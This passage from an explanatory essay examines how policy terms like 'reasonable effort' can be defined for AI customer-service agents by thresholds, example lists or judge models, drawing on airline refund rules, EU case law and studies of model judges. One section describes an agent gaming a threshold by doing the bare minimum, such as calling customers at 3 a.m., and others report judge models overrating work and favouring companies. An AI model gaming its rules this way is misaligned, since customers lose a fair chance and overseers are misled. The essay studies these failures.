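The limit causes a larger error by ignoring how much a delay matters to the passenger. The department gave a missed job interview as an example of how a late arrival can make a trip pointless. But an applicant who would miss her interview by arriving two hours late has no federal right to a refund, while a tourist starting a two-week holiday has one if he would arrive three hours late. Giving tourists this right costs the airline little, because passengers get the refund only if they give up the trip, and most tourists would rather fly. The applicant has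 no right to that choice, so she can't show in the same way how much the delay matters to her.

The distinction between domestic and international trips has odd results too. Suppose two passengers are booked on the same flight from Chicago to Denver, which will arrive four hours late. One is travelling only from Chicago, so she can refuse the flight and get a refund. The other has come from London on a single ticket, so her whole itinerary counts as international, and four hours is below the international limit.

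### When a new flight number counts as a cancellation

The rule also defines a cancelled flight as one that the airline sold under a particular flight number and then did not operate. If the airline changes only the number, the flight counts as cancelled even though the same plane leaves at the same time. Airlines pointed this out before the department adopted the rule. The department kept the definition because comparing each passenger's old and new flights would be slow and confusing, and few people would refuse a flight nearly identical to the one they had booked.

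After Alaska Airlines and Hawaiian Airlines merged, they needed to renumber tens of thousands of flights. In March 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation agreed not to enforce its refund rule against them for the renumbering. In December, the department's *Airline Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2025) extended the exception to all airlines, provided that they rebook passengers on the renumbered flight and make no significant change to the trip. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) reports that the exception now runs until July 2027. In May 2024, Congress had passed a law requiring refunds for cancelled flights without defining "cancelled flight", and the department is now working on a new definition.

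The three-hour and six-hour limits still applied in December 2026, according to Money Talks News' *You May Go Hungry*. A separate rule, due to take effect in February 2027, will change which delays count as within an airline's control. That may affect meals and hotel rooms, but CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back* reports that it does not change refund rights.

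### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest kind of rule to put into code, since a program only has to compare two numbers. Lisa Shay and John Nelson of the military academy at West Point tested this with Woodrow Hartzog and Greg Conti. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) lists their paper as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

Researchers fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed during an hour-long commute. They gave the data and the speed limits to 52 programmers, who each worked separately to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

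The programmers had to settle questions that the speed limit leaves open. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays slightly above the limit for ten minutes. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets, one that treats the whole stretch as an offence issues one, and one that allows a small margin issues none. A margin was reasonable because on hills the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit. Police officers with speed guns seldom have to decide how to count a long stretch of speeding, since they measure a car only briefly.

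The speed limit itself did not cause all of the spread. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had two weeks and no legal training, and they did not all work from the same instructions. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, and another received a written specification. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much lawyers would disagree, or how much programmers with identical instructions would. It does show that exact data and an exact limit are not enough to fix the number of offences.

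The same could happen with "at least two attempts". Suppose the shop's log contains these entries:

- The payment system sent an automatic notice that the card had failed.
- The agent sent an email.
- The mail server sent the same email again after an error.
- The agent phoned and hung up after one ring.

A programmer who counts every contact finds four attempts, while another finds one by counting only messages the agent wrote and calls that gave the customer time to answer. Their versions of the cancellation tool would treat this order differently, though both follow the policy's wording. The shop can avoid this by defining "attempt" and giving every programmer a few sample logs with the correct count.

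### Facts outside the measure

Replacing an open-textured term with a number also removes the agent's reason to consider anything else. Suppose a customer mentioned in a chat about another order that she was going into hospital for two days. Under "reasonable effort", the agent has a reason to wait until she is out. If the policy instead defines sufficient effort as two attempts to reach her over 24 hours, the agent can cancel her order while she is still in hospital and comply fully. A shop can reduce this problem by making the number a default that other facts can override, like the seven-call presumption in US debt collection, but then someone has to judge those facts.

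Replacing "appropriate compensation" with a fixed $10 voucher causes a similar loss. The customer in case 2, whose goods now cost $12 more, gets too little, and someone who found the same goods cheaper elsewhere gets $10 for a loss she did not suffer. A formula can do better because it can take a relevant fact into account. For example, the shop could pay the rise in price, up to $50. But the agent could not then give a voucher as an apology for a mistake that cost the customer nothing.

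### Behaviour at the threshold

A threshold gives people a reason to do just enough to meet it. Delta's move from two hours to the federal minimum of three is an example. The same can happen with individual decisions, as the payments for passengers whom an airline turns away from an overbooked flight illustrate. Under the terms that Spirit Airlines published in line with federal rules, the payment on a domestic trip depends on when the replacement flight is due to arrive. For a $300 fare, the minimum payments are:

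| Planned arrival after the original time | Minimum payment |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | $0 |
| More than 1 hour but less than 2 | $600 |
| 2 hours or more | $1,200 |

An airline that can choose between replacement flights arriving 1 hour 55 minutes late and 2 hours 5 minutes late saves $600 by choosing the earlier one, which also suits the passenger. But once the delay reaches two hours, the table gives the airline no further reason to hurry, even if it is choosing between flights that arrive three and nine hours late.

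The shop's agent could do only the minimum without intending to cheat. If the policy requires an email and a call over 24 hours, and the shop also rewards the agent for closing failed orders quickly, the best strategy is to send one email, make one call and cancel as soon as the 24 hours are up. The agent might make the call at three in the morning. A rule about calling hours would prevent that, but the shop would have to notice the problem first.

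Exact numbers can also make a policy look better founded than it is. The 24-hour limit came from an invented trial that compared only three waiting times, and the comments on domestic flights ranged from 90 minutes to four hours. A reader who sees only "24 hours" can't tell this. A manager who reads that the agent followed the rule in 99% of cancellations may conclude that 99% of customers had a fair chance to pay. The figure covers only what the log measures, so the customer in surgery would count as a success. It helps to record the limit's purpose and the reasons for its value next to the number, so that someone can revise it when those reasons no longer hold.

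### Why a company might accept the errors

A rule with known errors can be better than an agent's judgment. Suppose 950 of 1,000 cancellations are ordinary and 50 are unusual, and the threshold gets every ordinary case right and every unusual one wrong. The threshold makes 50 errors. An agent that applies "reasonable effort" makes 70 errors if it is right 93% of the time, but 30 if it is right 97% of the time. The shop can estimate both error rates from settled cases, and should give more weight to the errors that do more harm.

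A threshold's errors are also easier to plan for than those of an agent that decides the same case differently on different days. The shop can predict that the threshold will fail when the order is for flowers or the customer has only an email address, and can write exceptions or send those cases to a person. Customers can plan around a number too, so someone who knows she has 24 hours to call the bank can finish her shift first.

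Equal treatment is another reason to prefer a number. Two customers with identical logs get the same result, whatever their manner and whichever model the shop uses. The Department of Transportation defined "significant" for similar reasons, since passengers on different airlines had been getting different answers about the same delay. But a number guarantees equality only in what it measures. The customer in hospital and the one who ignores her email both get 24 hours, and whether that is equal treatment depends on whether their circumstances should matter.

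A number also makes the company easier to challenge. If the agent cancels after 19 hours, the customer can prove from the log that it broke a 24-hour rule. Under "reasonable effort", she would have to persuade someone at the company that 19 hours was too short.

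## Defining the term by a list of examples

The shop can define "reasonable effort" by describing some past cases, marking each one as reasonable or not, and having the agent compare new cases with them. The agent can then consider facts that no numeric threshold measures, such as a customer's stay in hospital. But few new cases will match an example exactly, so the shop also has to tell the agent what to do with a case that is not on the list.

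### Closed lists, open lists and lists with reasons

Suppose a returns policy lists two kinds of kettle that count as unused: those still sealed in the box, and those the customer took out only to look at. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle she has boiled once.

With a **closed list**, only the listed cases count, so the agent refuses any other. Its answers are easy to predict, but it must refuse even a kettle that lost its seal in the post and never left its box, because nobody thought to list that case.

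An **open list** gives examples and also covers cases that resemble them, usually by using a phrase such as "for example" or "including". It applies Endicott's similarity model to a policy. Boiling a kettle once is like taking it out to look at it, because in both cases the customer was only inspecting it, but it differs in that the kettle has now had water in it.

A **list with reasons** includes cases that fit the term and cases that don't, and explains each verdict. For example, a refund policy might list a kettle the customer took out to look at as unused, because the next buyer will notice no difference, and a kettle with limescale as used, because the next buyer will notice the limescale. That reasoning supports a refund for a kettle that has been boiled but is dry and spotless. The same kettle would probably not qualify if the stated reason were hygiene.

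### "Extraordinary circumstances" in European courts

The European Union took 13 years to decide whether to define the open-textured term "extraordinary circumstances" by a list, and what kind of list to use. A 2004 regulation requires airlines to pay passengers fixed compensation, currently €250 to €600, when they cancel a flight at short notice. The EU's Court of Justice later extended this to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. An airline does not have to pay if it proves that the cause was extraordinary circumstances that it could not have avoided even by taking all reasonable measures. The regulation did not define the term. According to the law firm CMS's *New European Regulation on Air Passenger Rights*, the vagueness of such concepts led to extensive litigation, including cases about strikes, bird collisions and bomb alerts.

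The Court developed a test with two conditions. The event must not be inherent in the normal running of the airline, and it must be beyond the airline's actual control. The European Parliament's *Air passenger rights* (2026) summarises several rulings:

- In 2008, the Court held that an unexpected technical fault does not count, unless it comes from a hidden manufacturing defect or from sabotage or terrorism.
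- In 2021, it held that a strike by the airline's own staff does not count.
- In 2023, it held that the sudden illness or death of an essential crew member shortly before departure does not count.

In October 2025, the Court ruled that a lightning strike to an aircraft can count as an "extraordinary circumstance", as Agence Europe's *A lightning strike to an aircraft may constitute an ‘extraordinary circumstance’* reports. The passenger in that case reached Vienna more than seven hours late.

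The verdicts are a poor guide to new cases without the reasons behind them. A person who knew only the verdicts might expect a pilot's sudden death to count as well, since it is as hard to foresee as lightning and as far beyond the airline's control. But it fails the other condition, because finding replacements for absent staff is part of running an airline.

### From two open lists to one

The European Commission proposed revising the regulation in 2013, but the proposal stalled for over a decade in the Council, where the governments of the member states meet. Kiss (2026), in *Air passenger rights*, names the definition of extraordinary circumstances as one of the governments' main disagreements.

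In June 2025, the governments agreed on two open lists, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2025). One list gave circumstances that count as extraordinary, such as war, collisions with birds, and the illness or death of a crew member away from the airline's home bases. The other gave circumstances that do not count, such as late check-in and technical problems that preventive maintenance could have fixed. The governments chose to depart from the Court's 2023 ruling by including crew illness away from base.

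In January 2026, the Parliament voted for a closed list, to which the Commission could add items later. It argued that greater clarity would make enforcement more effective and consistent. But a closed list also makes the exact wording of each item more important. The governments had written "contaminated runway", while the Parliament referred to an airport closure caused by petrol on a runway. An airline delayed by spilt hydraulic oil could not rely on the Parliament's item, however similar the two events were. It would need another item that fitted, such as the one on runway closures by the authorities.

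The two sides agreed on a single open list in June 2026. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026), combines the list with a definition that repeats the Court's two conditions. An event counts as listed only if it matches every element of an item. An unlisted event can still qualify if it meets both conditions, assessed case by case. The Commission should review the list every five years.

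This is now law, but airlines do not have to follow it yet. The EU published it on 2 October 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/2202, and it entered into force on 22 October, according to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026). Most of the new rules apply from 23 October 2027. Until then, the 2004 regulation and the Court's rulings govern every claim.

### What the final list leaves in dispute

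The European Commission expects the list to bring "greater clarity and predictability" (*Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights*, 2026). Austria abstained from the final vote and objected that the text raises "many new questions of interpretation". Portugal voted in favour but regretted that the list omits drone interference and widespread power cuts at airports, safety shortcomings, and the death or sudden illness of crew members away from base. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 261/2004* (2026) records both statements.

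The list does not mention drones, but some drone incidents fit other items. If the authorities close a runway because of a drone, the item on runway closures probably applies. If a pilot breaks off a landing to avoid a drone and the runway stays open, the airline has to argue that the drone was a security risk caused by an unlawful act, or that the incident meets the two general conditions.

The list includes power cuts only when they fully or partly close an airport. If a power cut stops the baggage belts for four hours while flights continue, it is unclear whether the airport has partly closed.

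Crew illness is on the list only if it occurs after departure and forces the flight to divert or stop. Suppose a pilot falls ill in a hotel abroad the night before a flight. That situation is not on the list, but because the list is open, the omission alone does not defeat the airline's case. However, the Court's 2023 ruling counts against the airline, and a passenger can add that the governments' draft included this situation and the final text does not.

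A shop that drafts an open list faces the same problem, because someone may later assume that a case missing from the list was deliberately excluded. The shop can avoid this by recording the cases it considered and rejected. The governments' draft did this by listing circumstances that do not count, but the final annex has no such list.

Even a listed item can have borderline cases. A strike at the airline counts as an extraordinary circumstance if it arises from demands that "only public authorities can satisfy", such as a change in the state retirement age. The item does not specify whether a strike over both the retirement age and pay counts. An airline that proves extraordinary circumstances must also show that it took "all reasonable measures", so the outcome depends on a second open-textured term as well as the one the list helps to define.

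### Examples in the prompt and files of past decisions

The simplest way to give an agent examples is to write them into its policy or prompt, so that it has the same few in every conversation. The shop can also keep a growing file of past decisions to use as precedents. When a new case arrives, a search program finds the most similar past cases in the file and adds them to the prompt.

*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a system that searches a file of precedents to judge whether images break a policy. The system retrieves the most relevant precedent and shows the model the reasoning recorded with it. The whole file would be more text than the model can read at once, and irrelevant examples can make the model's decisions worse.

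*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system for moderating online content in which no language model makes the final decision. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold. If a new post is at least that similar, the case counts as one vote for or against the post. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the stored cases. The comparison is repeatable, but it brings back the problems of a numeric threshold, since someone has to choose which features the similarity score measures and how high to set each threshold.

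The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that developers should specify AI systems' behaviour through rules and cases together. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), he writes that a model told only to be fair applies whatever sense of "fair" it picked up in training, which is hard to predict. If it also receives a set of fair decisions, it can look for a pattern in them, and the people who chose the cases have a better idea of what that pattern is.

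Caputo draws on a method that researchers at the University of Washington proposed for building a collection of cases:

1. The researchers collect real cases, such as questions from an online forum for legal advice.
2. Experts compare possible responses and explain which facts would change their preference.
3. A language model writes new versions of each case in which those facts vary.
4. Members of the public judge the responses to the new versions.

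When he wrote his essay, nobody had used the method to train a model, but a shop could use it to write examples for a prompt. The shop could start with case 6, the two emails over six hours about a $900 order. If its supervisors said that the price mattered, a model could write versions of the case with orders of $15, $100 and $400 for them to decide.

An earlier paper, *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), points out that a language model writing examples of a term may mostly produce ones near the term's core. The shop could end up with twenty versions of the easy cases and none that help with case 6. Asking experts which facts matter should reduce this risk, because the model then has to vary those facts.

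### Whether examples make models apply a policy better

Examples can work about as well as a written policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues had models moderate posts from the social network Bluesky, using either the platform's policy or examples of earlier decisions. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses harmful posts or flags harmless ones. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the small difference means little. However, using examples roughly tripled the price and the time for the commercial models.

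The 0.59 was the best score with examples, after Majumdar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, one of which was random. A shop may not do as well with the first examples it picks, so it should try more than one way of choosing them before it builds a search system.

Adding examples to rules seems to help a little, mostly where the rules call for judgment. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) tested a system that checks images against written safety rules. When the system was also given three retrieved past cases for each decision, its scores rose in all four fields. The largest gains were 2.1 points in construction and 2.4 in advertising, where compliance more often depends on context.

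In borderline cases, the decisions attached to the examples can have a much larger effect. Yao and colleagues gave models 65 borderline requests, each with three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few facts changed. Each past case ended with a recorded decision. Switching all three decisions from "deny" to "approve", with nothing else changed, raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

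One of these requests came from the customer whose game had lost its online mode. DeepSeek approved her refund in one of six runs without past cases, in none when the past cases ended in denials, and in all six when they ended in approvals. With either set of past cases, the model gave the same answer in every run, but the recorded decisions determined which answer it gave.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often when the facts of the past cases supported approval than when they supported denial. Contrast may explain this, since three hours of play looks worse next to three cases of less than two hours. The drop was about as large for requests that human annotators would approve (25 points) as for those they would deny (23 points), so the model does not seem to have been correcting its mistakes, though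 both estimates are imprecise. Similarly, the six-hour effort in case 6 may look poor next to the 48 hours in case 1 and generous next to the three quick calls in case 3.

Past cases that nearly copied the current request also had the most influence. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, switching the decisions in these cases moved approvals by 43 points, compared with only 9 for cases that closely resembled a different request under the same policy. A good search program looks for close matches, so it will find the cases that influence the model most. If one of them contains a mistake, the agent is likely to repeat it for customers in the most similar situations.

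Yao and colleagues varied the order of the past cases between runs, so their averages do not show whether order matters. But the order of an agent's own work can matter, because its earlier decisions act as examples. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), models worked through a queue in which a rule restricted some items. After correctly releasing an unrestricted item, every model tested became more likely to release a similar-looking restricted item later in the queue. One such precedent was enough to have this effect, and three more added little.

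Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of the effect in every model, and it worked better than repeating the rule where the two were compared. The shop could apply this by starting every case with the facts that decide it, such as "Customer replied: no" and "Address works: yes". An agent that has just cancelled ten orders correctly would then be less likely to overlook that the eleventh customer has replied.

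### A list for the invented clause

The five settled cases give the shop a short list with reasons:

A policy can define "reasonable effort" by giving examples of what counts and what doesn't, with a reason for each. Two emails and a call over 48 hours count, because the customer had time to see a message and act on it. One message that the customer answered also counts, because the customer then knows about the problem. One email and a cancellation an hour later don't count, because many people do not check their email every hour. Three calls within ten minutes don't count either, because someone who cannot take the first call probably cannot take the others. Nor do two emails to an address known to bounce, because they could not arrive.

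Case 6 matches none of these examples. If only the listed reasonable efforts count as reasonable, the agent has not done enough and must keep trying. If only the listed unreasonable efforts count as unreasonable, the agent has done enough and may cancel. The shop therefore has to specify which list is complete.

If both are open, the agent has to decide which example case 6 resembles most. It can ignore cases 4 and 5, since a single fact settles each of them and case 6 has neither fact. The table compares the others.

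| Fact | Case 6 | Case 1 (yes) | Case 2 (no) | Case 3 (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two attempts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Phoned the customer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waited at least 24 hours | No | Yes | No | No |
| Emailed the customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waited at least 3 hours | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who cares about attempts, phone calls and a full day's wait will compare the top three rows. Case 6 matches case 1 on one of these facts and cases 2 and 3 on two each, so this person will conclude that the effort was not reasonable. Someone who cares about attempts, emails and a wait of a few hours will compare the first row and the last two. Case 6 matches case 1 on all three of these facts and cases 2 and 3 on only one each, so this person will conclude that the effort was reasonable. Across all five rows, case 6 matches cases 1 and 2 on three facts each.

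Every row is accurate, and both choices of facts are sensible. But the examples don't specify how to measure similarity, so the agent has to supply its own measure, and a different model may supply a different one. A search program has the same problem, because its similarity score also weights some features more than others.

The reasons help more than the bare facts because they apply to details the examples don't mention, such as the time of day. The reason in case 1 is that the customer had time to see a message and act on it. If the agent sent its emails at 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., most people would have had a chance to see at least one of them. If it sent them at 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., the customer probably slept through both, and the case is closer to the three quick calls.

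They do not show whether the price matters, because none of the five cases mentions a price. The shop could fill this gap with a pair of examples that differ in a single fact:

> - Two emails over six hours are reasonable for a $15 order, because the customer has little to lose.
> - The same two emails are not reasonable for a $900 order, because the customer has much more to lose and a phone call would take little effort.

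From the two examples, the agent can learn that price can change the answer. But the shop settled case 6 only by deciding it itself, and an agent with a $300 order still has to judge which example is closer.

### Anchoring and conflicting examples

The choice of examples also influences the agent. Suppose the shop explains "appropriate compensation" with three examples, vouchers for $5, $10 and $15. The agent may then treat $15 as a maximum, although nobody set one, and offer too little to the customer who has to pay $12 more for her goods and lost an afternoon on the phone. A list drawn from complaints may consist mostly of refusals, because customers seldom complain about decisions in their favour. The results of Yao and colleagues suggest that such a list could make the agent refuse more borderline requests.

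Adding examples reduces the number of unlisted cases but makes conflicts more likely. Say one supervisor decides that two emails over six hours were too little for a $900 order. In December, when the warehouse is full, another supervisor accepts two emails over five hours for an $850 order. If the file records only the emails, the order values and the verdicts, the two decisions contradict each other, and an agent with an $870 order may follow whichever one the search program ranks higher. Recording that the warehouse was full would let the agent tell that the December decision was an exception.

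Courts have rules for these conflicts, such as that a higher court can overrule a lower one. A shop's file has no such rules unless someone writes them, and Caputo acknowledges that his proposal would need a way to decide how much weight to give each precedent. The shop could give senior supervisors the final word, let newer decisions replace older ones, and remove examples that no longer fit the policy.

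The risk is greatest if the agent's own decisions go into the file without review. Suppose a model would approve a certain kind of request half the time, but follows the first decision once it is in the file. Every later customer then gets the same answer, which was determined by chance. The file would make this look like a settled practice, though nobody at the shop had considered the question. The shop can prevent this by adding a decision only after a person has approved it and written down the reason.

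## Leaving the decision to a judge model

A shop that doesn't want to settle every case in advance can have a second language model, called a judge model, decide whether the agent's effort was reasonable. The judge doesn't need a numeric threshold or an example that matches the case. But "reasonable" is as open to interpretation for the judge as for the agent, so the shop has to find out what standard the judge applies.

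### Before the action or after the conversation

The shop can use the judge during a conversation or after it. When the agent calls the cancellation tool, the software can hold the call while the judge reads the record so far. If the judge finds the effort sufficient, the tool runs. If not, the agent gets a message about what is missing. After the conversation, the judge can score the finished record, and the shop can use the scores to monitor the agent or compare two versions of it.

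A judge model can save an order only if it runs before the cancellation. In case 2, where the agent was about to cancel an hour after a single email, the judge could delay the cancellation. If the judge runs on the record the next day, it can only flag that the agent cancelled too soon. But the shop then has time to run it several times on each record and have a person check some of its verdicts before anyone relies on them.

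In case 6, a judge that reviews the decision before the cancellation can tell the agent to phone the customer and wait another day. Few people would then call the effort too small, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether two emails over six hours were enough for a $900 order. But a judge that always requires another attempt would make the shop hold the goods indefinitely, so the policy also needs a limit after which the agent may cancel anyway.

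In both positions the judge needs the same material:

- **The clause**, in the policy's own words.
- **Its purpose**, if the clause doesn't state it.
- **A scoring guide**, which lists the possible verdicts, what each one means and which facts count.
- **The record**, with times, channels, delivery results and the value of the order. It should come from the system's log, because an agent's own summary might leave out that an email bounced.

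### A judge that can block the agent

In PolicyGuard, a system built by Kang and colleagues, a judge model checks any tool call that would change a record before the call runs. Calls that only look up information skip this check. The judge receives the proposed call, the company's policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation, including the tools' results. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences on what to do next. It is instructed to rely only on values that the tools have confirmed, not on the customer's claims.

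The agent attempted each of 50 airline tasks four times, and the same model served as both agent and judge. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent got right all four times.

| Model | Without a judge | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should have refused the customer's request. With the judge, all three models refused every time. In the other 26 tasks, where the agent had to change a booking, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall gain was only about one percentage point in the simulated shop and a simulated telephone company.

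A separate judge worked better than having the agent review its own calls. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its success rate rose from 46% to 50%. The separate judge cost about one cent per conversation and added 13 seconds to the average task, or 45 seconds with Gemini.

The checklist caused some of the judge's mistakes. A model had written it from the policy, and the researchers compared it with the policy's 43 requirements. It stated 34 of them exactly, covered eight in part and missed one. It also included requirements that weren't in the policy. In one task, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini judge blocked the change because this was not the literal answer "yes". The agent completed that task four times out of four without the judge, but only once with it.

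A checklist for "reasonable effort" could cause the same kind of problem. If one item reads "at least two attempts", the judge may block a cancellation in case 5, where the customer answered the first message. Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the judge the full policy and telling it that the checklist is only a guide. When they removed the policy and made every item mandatory, the share of blocked calls rose from 44% to 60%, and success on tasks that required a change fell from 44% of attempts to 29%.

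Most of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as getting the customer's consent, so PolicyGuard's results are good evidence that a judge model can catch skipped steps, but they provide little evidence about whether it can decide what is reasonable.

### Whether models and people find the same things reasonable

Patel and colleagues tested this by asking 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, including the 13 from Tobia's study of legal disputes. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal one. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question, answering with only a number. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models, or the same ones allowed to reason first, might answer differently.

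One question, close to the shop's business, was how many weeks a customer can reasonably take to return a product bought online when the warranty sets no limit. The models allowed slightly less time than people did. The probability that a randomly chosen model answer allowed more time than a randomly chosen human answer was 0.41, counting ties as half, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The models' answers also varied less. At least half were within one week of their median, compared with two weeks for people.

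The rest of the results were similar. The models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's on 19 of the 25 questions, but the difference was large on only four. The models' answers also usually varied less than people's, and on some questions the variation almost disappeared. For example, nearly all the models answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs, while people gave a range of answers. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. A judge model that does this might apply "24 hours" to flowers due tomorrow as readily as to a sofa.

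The models' answers also tended to favour companies and the government:

| Quantity | Median answer of people | Median answer of models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Months an employer can keep a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
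| Weeks a person waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |

These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers did not choose the questions to test for a lean. Some answers may also reflect the law rather than a judgment. For example, US law generally gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and the models may have recalled that number. Patel and colleagues consider the question about returns ambiguous on this point, though a shorter return period would usually suit the shop.

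A bias towards companies matters more when the company controls the judge. The shop is one party to the dispute, yet it chooses the model, writes the prompt and decides when to replace either. If the judge's decisions favour customers too much, the shop will notice the cost of holding unpaid orders. If they favour the shop too much, the agent cancels those orders sooner, and few customers will learn that a model assessed how hard the agent tried to reach them. The shop is therefore more likely to correct an error that costs it money than one that saves it money. A single judge also applies the same bias to every cancellation, whereas a team of supervisors usually includes both strict and lenient people.

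### The factors and their weight

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reports more favourable results. He repeated three published experiments, on negligence, consent and contracts, with models in place of people. The models made about 10,000 decisions, each in a new session with no memory of the others and with a randomly chosen version of the story. A model therefore couldn't compare the versions and adjust its answers to what the experimenter seemed to expect.

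The models reproduced several patterns that a reader of a law textbook would not expect. When judging negligence, the models, like human participants, gave more weight to what other people usually do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. They also rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, which is closer to the view of ordinary consumers than to that of elite lawyers.

However, Arbel found that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. They exaggerate some effects and understate others. This fits the results of Patel and colleagues, whose models were usually roughly right but often gave a different number from people. In case 6, a judge model would probably recognise that the $900 price and the lack of a phone call count against the agent. Its answer on whether they outweigh the two emails would be less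 trustworthy, because that depends on how much each factor matters.

Arbel recommends using models as a reference, like a dictionary, and not to make the final decision. The shop could follow this advice by asking several models which facts might matter and then having its supervisors decide how much weight to give them.

### Judges that agree and are still wrong

A judge that counted only attempts would approve the three quick calls in case 3 every time, and a second judge that also counted only attempts would not reveal the mistake.

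*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem. In the study, GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared its analyses of 22 cases with the court's own reasoning and rated how thoroughly it did each step on a scale from 1 to 5. Three judge models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, rated the analyses in the same way.

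The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the judge models and only 0.09 among the students. But the judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33, so the models shared a standard that differed from the students'.

The students' alpha is low partly because alpha discounts agreement expected by chance. They came within one point of each other on 87% of these ratings, but most of their scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement. Such a narrow range also tends to weaken correlations, so the judges may have been closer to the students than the correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 suggest. The judges agreed with each other no better than the students did on whether the analyses were concise. Both groups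 also ranked the three prompts tried with GPT-5.4 in the same order. A shop could therefore put more trust in a judge's comparison of two versions of its agent than in the score for a single conversation.

The last step of the court's test is to decide whether a restriction was "necessary in a democratic society", which requires weighing interests against each other. Of all the steps, this one most resembles deciding what is reasonable. The students thought GPT-5.4 did worst at it, and Raina and colleagues report that the judge models overrated GPT-5.4's work there.

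### A pass mark of 4

Judge models can also disagree about whether any conversation is good enough, even when they agree on which ones are better. The DRIP-R study of product returns used GPT-5.4 to score conversations, and Borkakoty and colleagues checked its scores against human ratings of 30 of them. They put five of these into the judge's prompt as examples and kept the other 25 for testing.

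On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave the same score as the human raters 45% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. Coming within one point is not very demanding, since a judge that scored every conversation 4 would do so whenever the human rating was 3, 4 or 5. The judge's scores were 0.33 points too high on average. The true figure may be larger, because when two raters disagreed and did not settle on a score, the researchers usually took the higher one. People found the task hard too, and two raters gave the same score only 23% of the time before discussing their ratings.

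The researchers then had two more models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5, score 320 conversations that GPT-5.4 had also scored. Across all criteria, Claude gave an average score of 3.10, GPT-5.4 gave 3.20 and Mistral gave 4.17. The gap was widest on whether the agent had followed the policy, where Mistral averaged 4.63 and the other two averaged about 2.6.

Suppose a shop decides that an agent passes if it scores at least 4 for following the policy. The average conversation would then pass under Mistral and fail under either of the other judges. Three invented conversations show how this can happen even when two judges rank everything in the same order:

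| Conversation | Harsh judge | Lenient judge | Verdicts with a pass mark of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | Fail and pass |
| B | 2 | 4 | Fail and pass |
| C | 1 | 3 | Fail and fail |

A pass mark of 2 for the harsh judge and 4 for the lenient one would give identical verdicts. The shop therefore can't interpret a pass mark until it has compared that judge's scores with decisions by people. The rankings by Mistral and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of only 0.51, so real scores would not line up this neatly. It's often simpler to drop the scale and ask the judge whether the agent complied, with a written description of each possible answer.

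### One reading out of several

People's answers have so far been the measure of a good judge, but people disagree about case 6, and a judge that answers "reasonable" hides that disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people usually work out what the term should mean. The paper includes vagueness under "ambiguity".

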